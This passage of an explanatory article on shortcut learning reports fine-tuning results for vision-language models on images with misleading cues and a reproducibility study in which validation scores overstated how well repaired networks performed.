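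| Training images | Qwen, unseen cues | Qwen, ordinary images | Llama, unseen cues | Llama, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 35.2 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 73.4 |
| Originals with cues | 45.6 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 66.5 |
| Generated images with cues | 78.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Generated and ordinary images | 64.8 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 64.7 |

The improvement on unseen cues is large, although each test covered only about 25 of them. Yang and colleagues interpret the loss on ordinary images as a sign that some of the models' usual accuracy comes from shortcuts, much as the background helps a model recognize most cows. The models may also have learned a cruder rule of avoiding whichever answer looks most obvious, since this would work on the generated training images, which all contained a cue pointing to a wrong answer. That rule would improve accuracy on unseen cues but reduce it on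 ordinary images.

A warning in the prompt required far fewer resources but was less effective. Telling GPT-4o to look out for misleading features raised its accuracy on the original images from 16% to 42%, about the level of chance, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by two percentage points.

### Repairs that look better than they are

A developer who repairs a shortcut needs a reliable way to tell whether the repair worked. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five repair methods on small datasets, most of which had a misleading feature that nearly always matched the label. In one dataset, 98% of the tumour images came from one hospital and 98% of the healthy ones from another, and the two hospitals' images differed in colour. Before any repair, the network correctly classified 99% of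 its validation images (labelled images set aside for choosing between versions), but only 55% of the images in a test set where every combination of hospital and diagnosis was equally common.

The most consistently successful method also trained the model on copies of the training images in which only the misleading feature was changed. It raised accuracy on the balanced tumour test to 79%. For smiling faces that usually carried a more visible watermark, accuracy rose from 51% to 80%. But in a second version of the tumour data, where the feature was misleading for only one of the two diagnoses, accuracy stayed at 75.4%. The method also had an advantage over the others, because a network trained on unbiased data labelled the altered images in place of a human expert.

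Validation scores consistently overstated how well the repaired networks would do on the test. In most datasets, the validation set contained only two images of each rare combination, so a network could score only 0%, 50% or 100% on that combination. A repaired network that is right on 60% of such images will get both right 36% of the time. If a developer tries 20 equally good settings and their results are independent, at least one is almost certain to get a perfect score by luck.

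The validation scores also sometimes led to a poor choice. On images of ovarian follicles, the version of one method that scored best in validation reached 76.6% on the test, while a version that differed in one setting would have reached 81.1%. This validation set had about a dozen examples of the rarest combination, so having a few more than two examples is not necessarily enough to choose well.

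Most of the methods also need labels for the misleading feature, which developers rarely have. When Delzer and Bender used software to help find that feature in the follicle images, many of the labels were wrong, and one method's validation scores were no longer useful for predicting its test scores. The version they selected scored 68.8% on the test, while the network had scored 72.5% before the repair.
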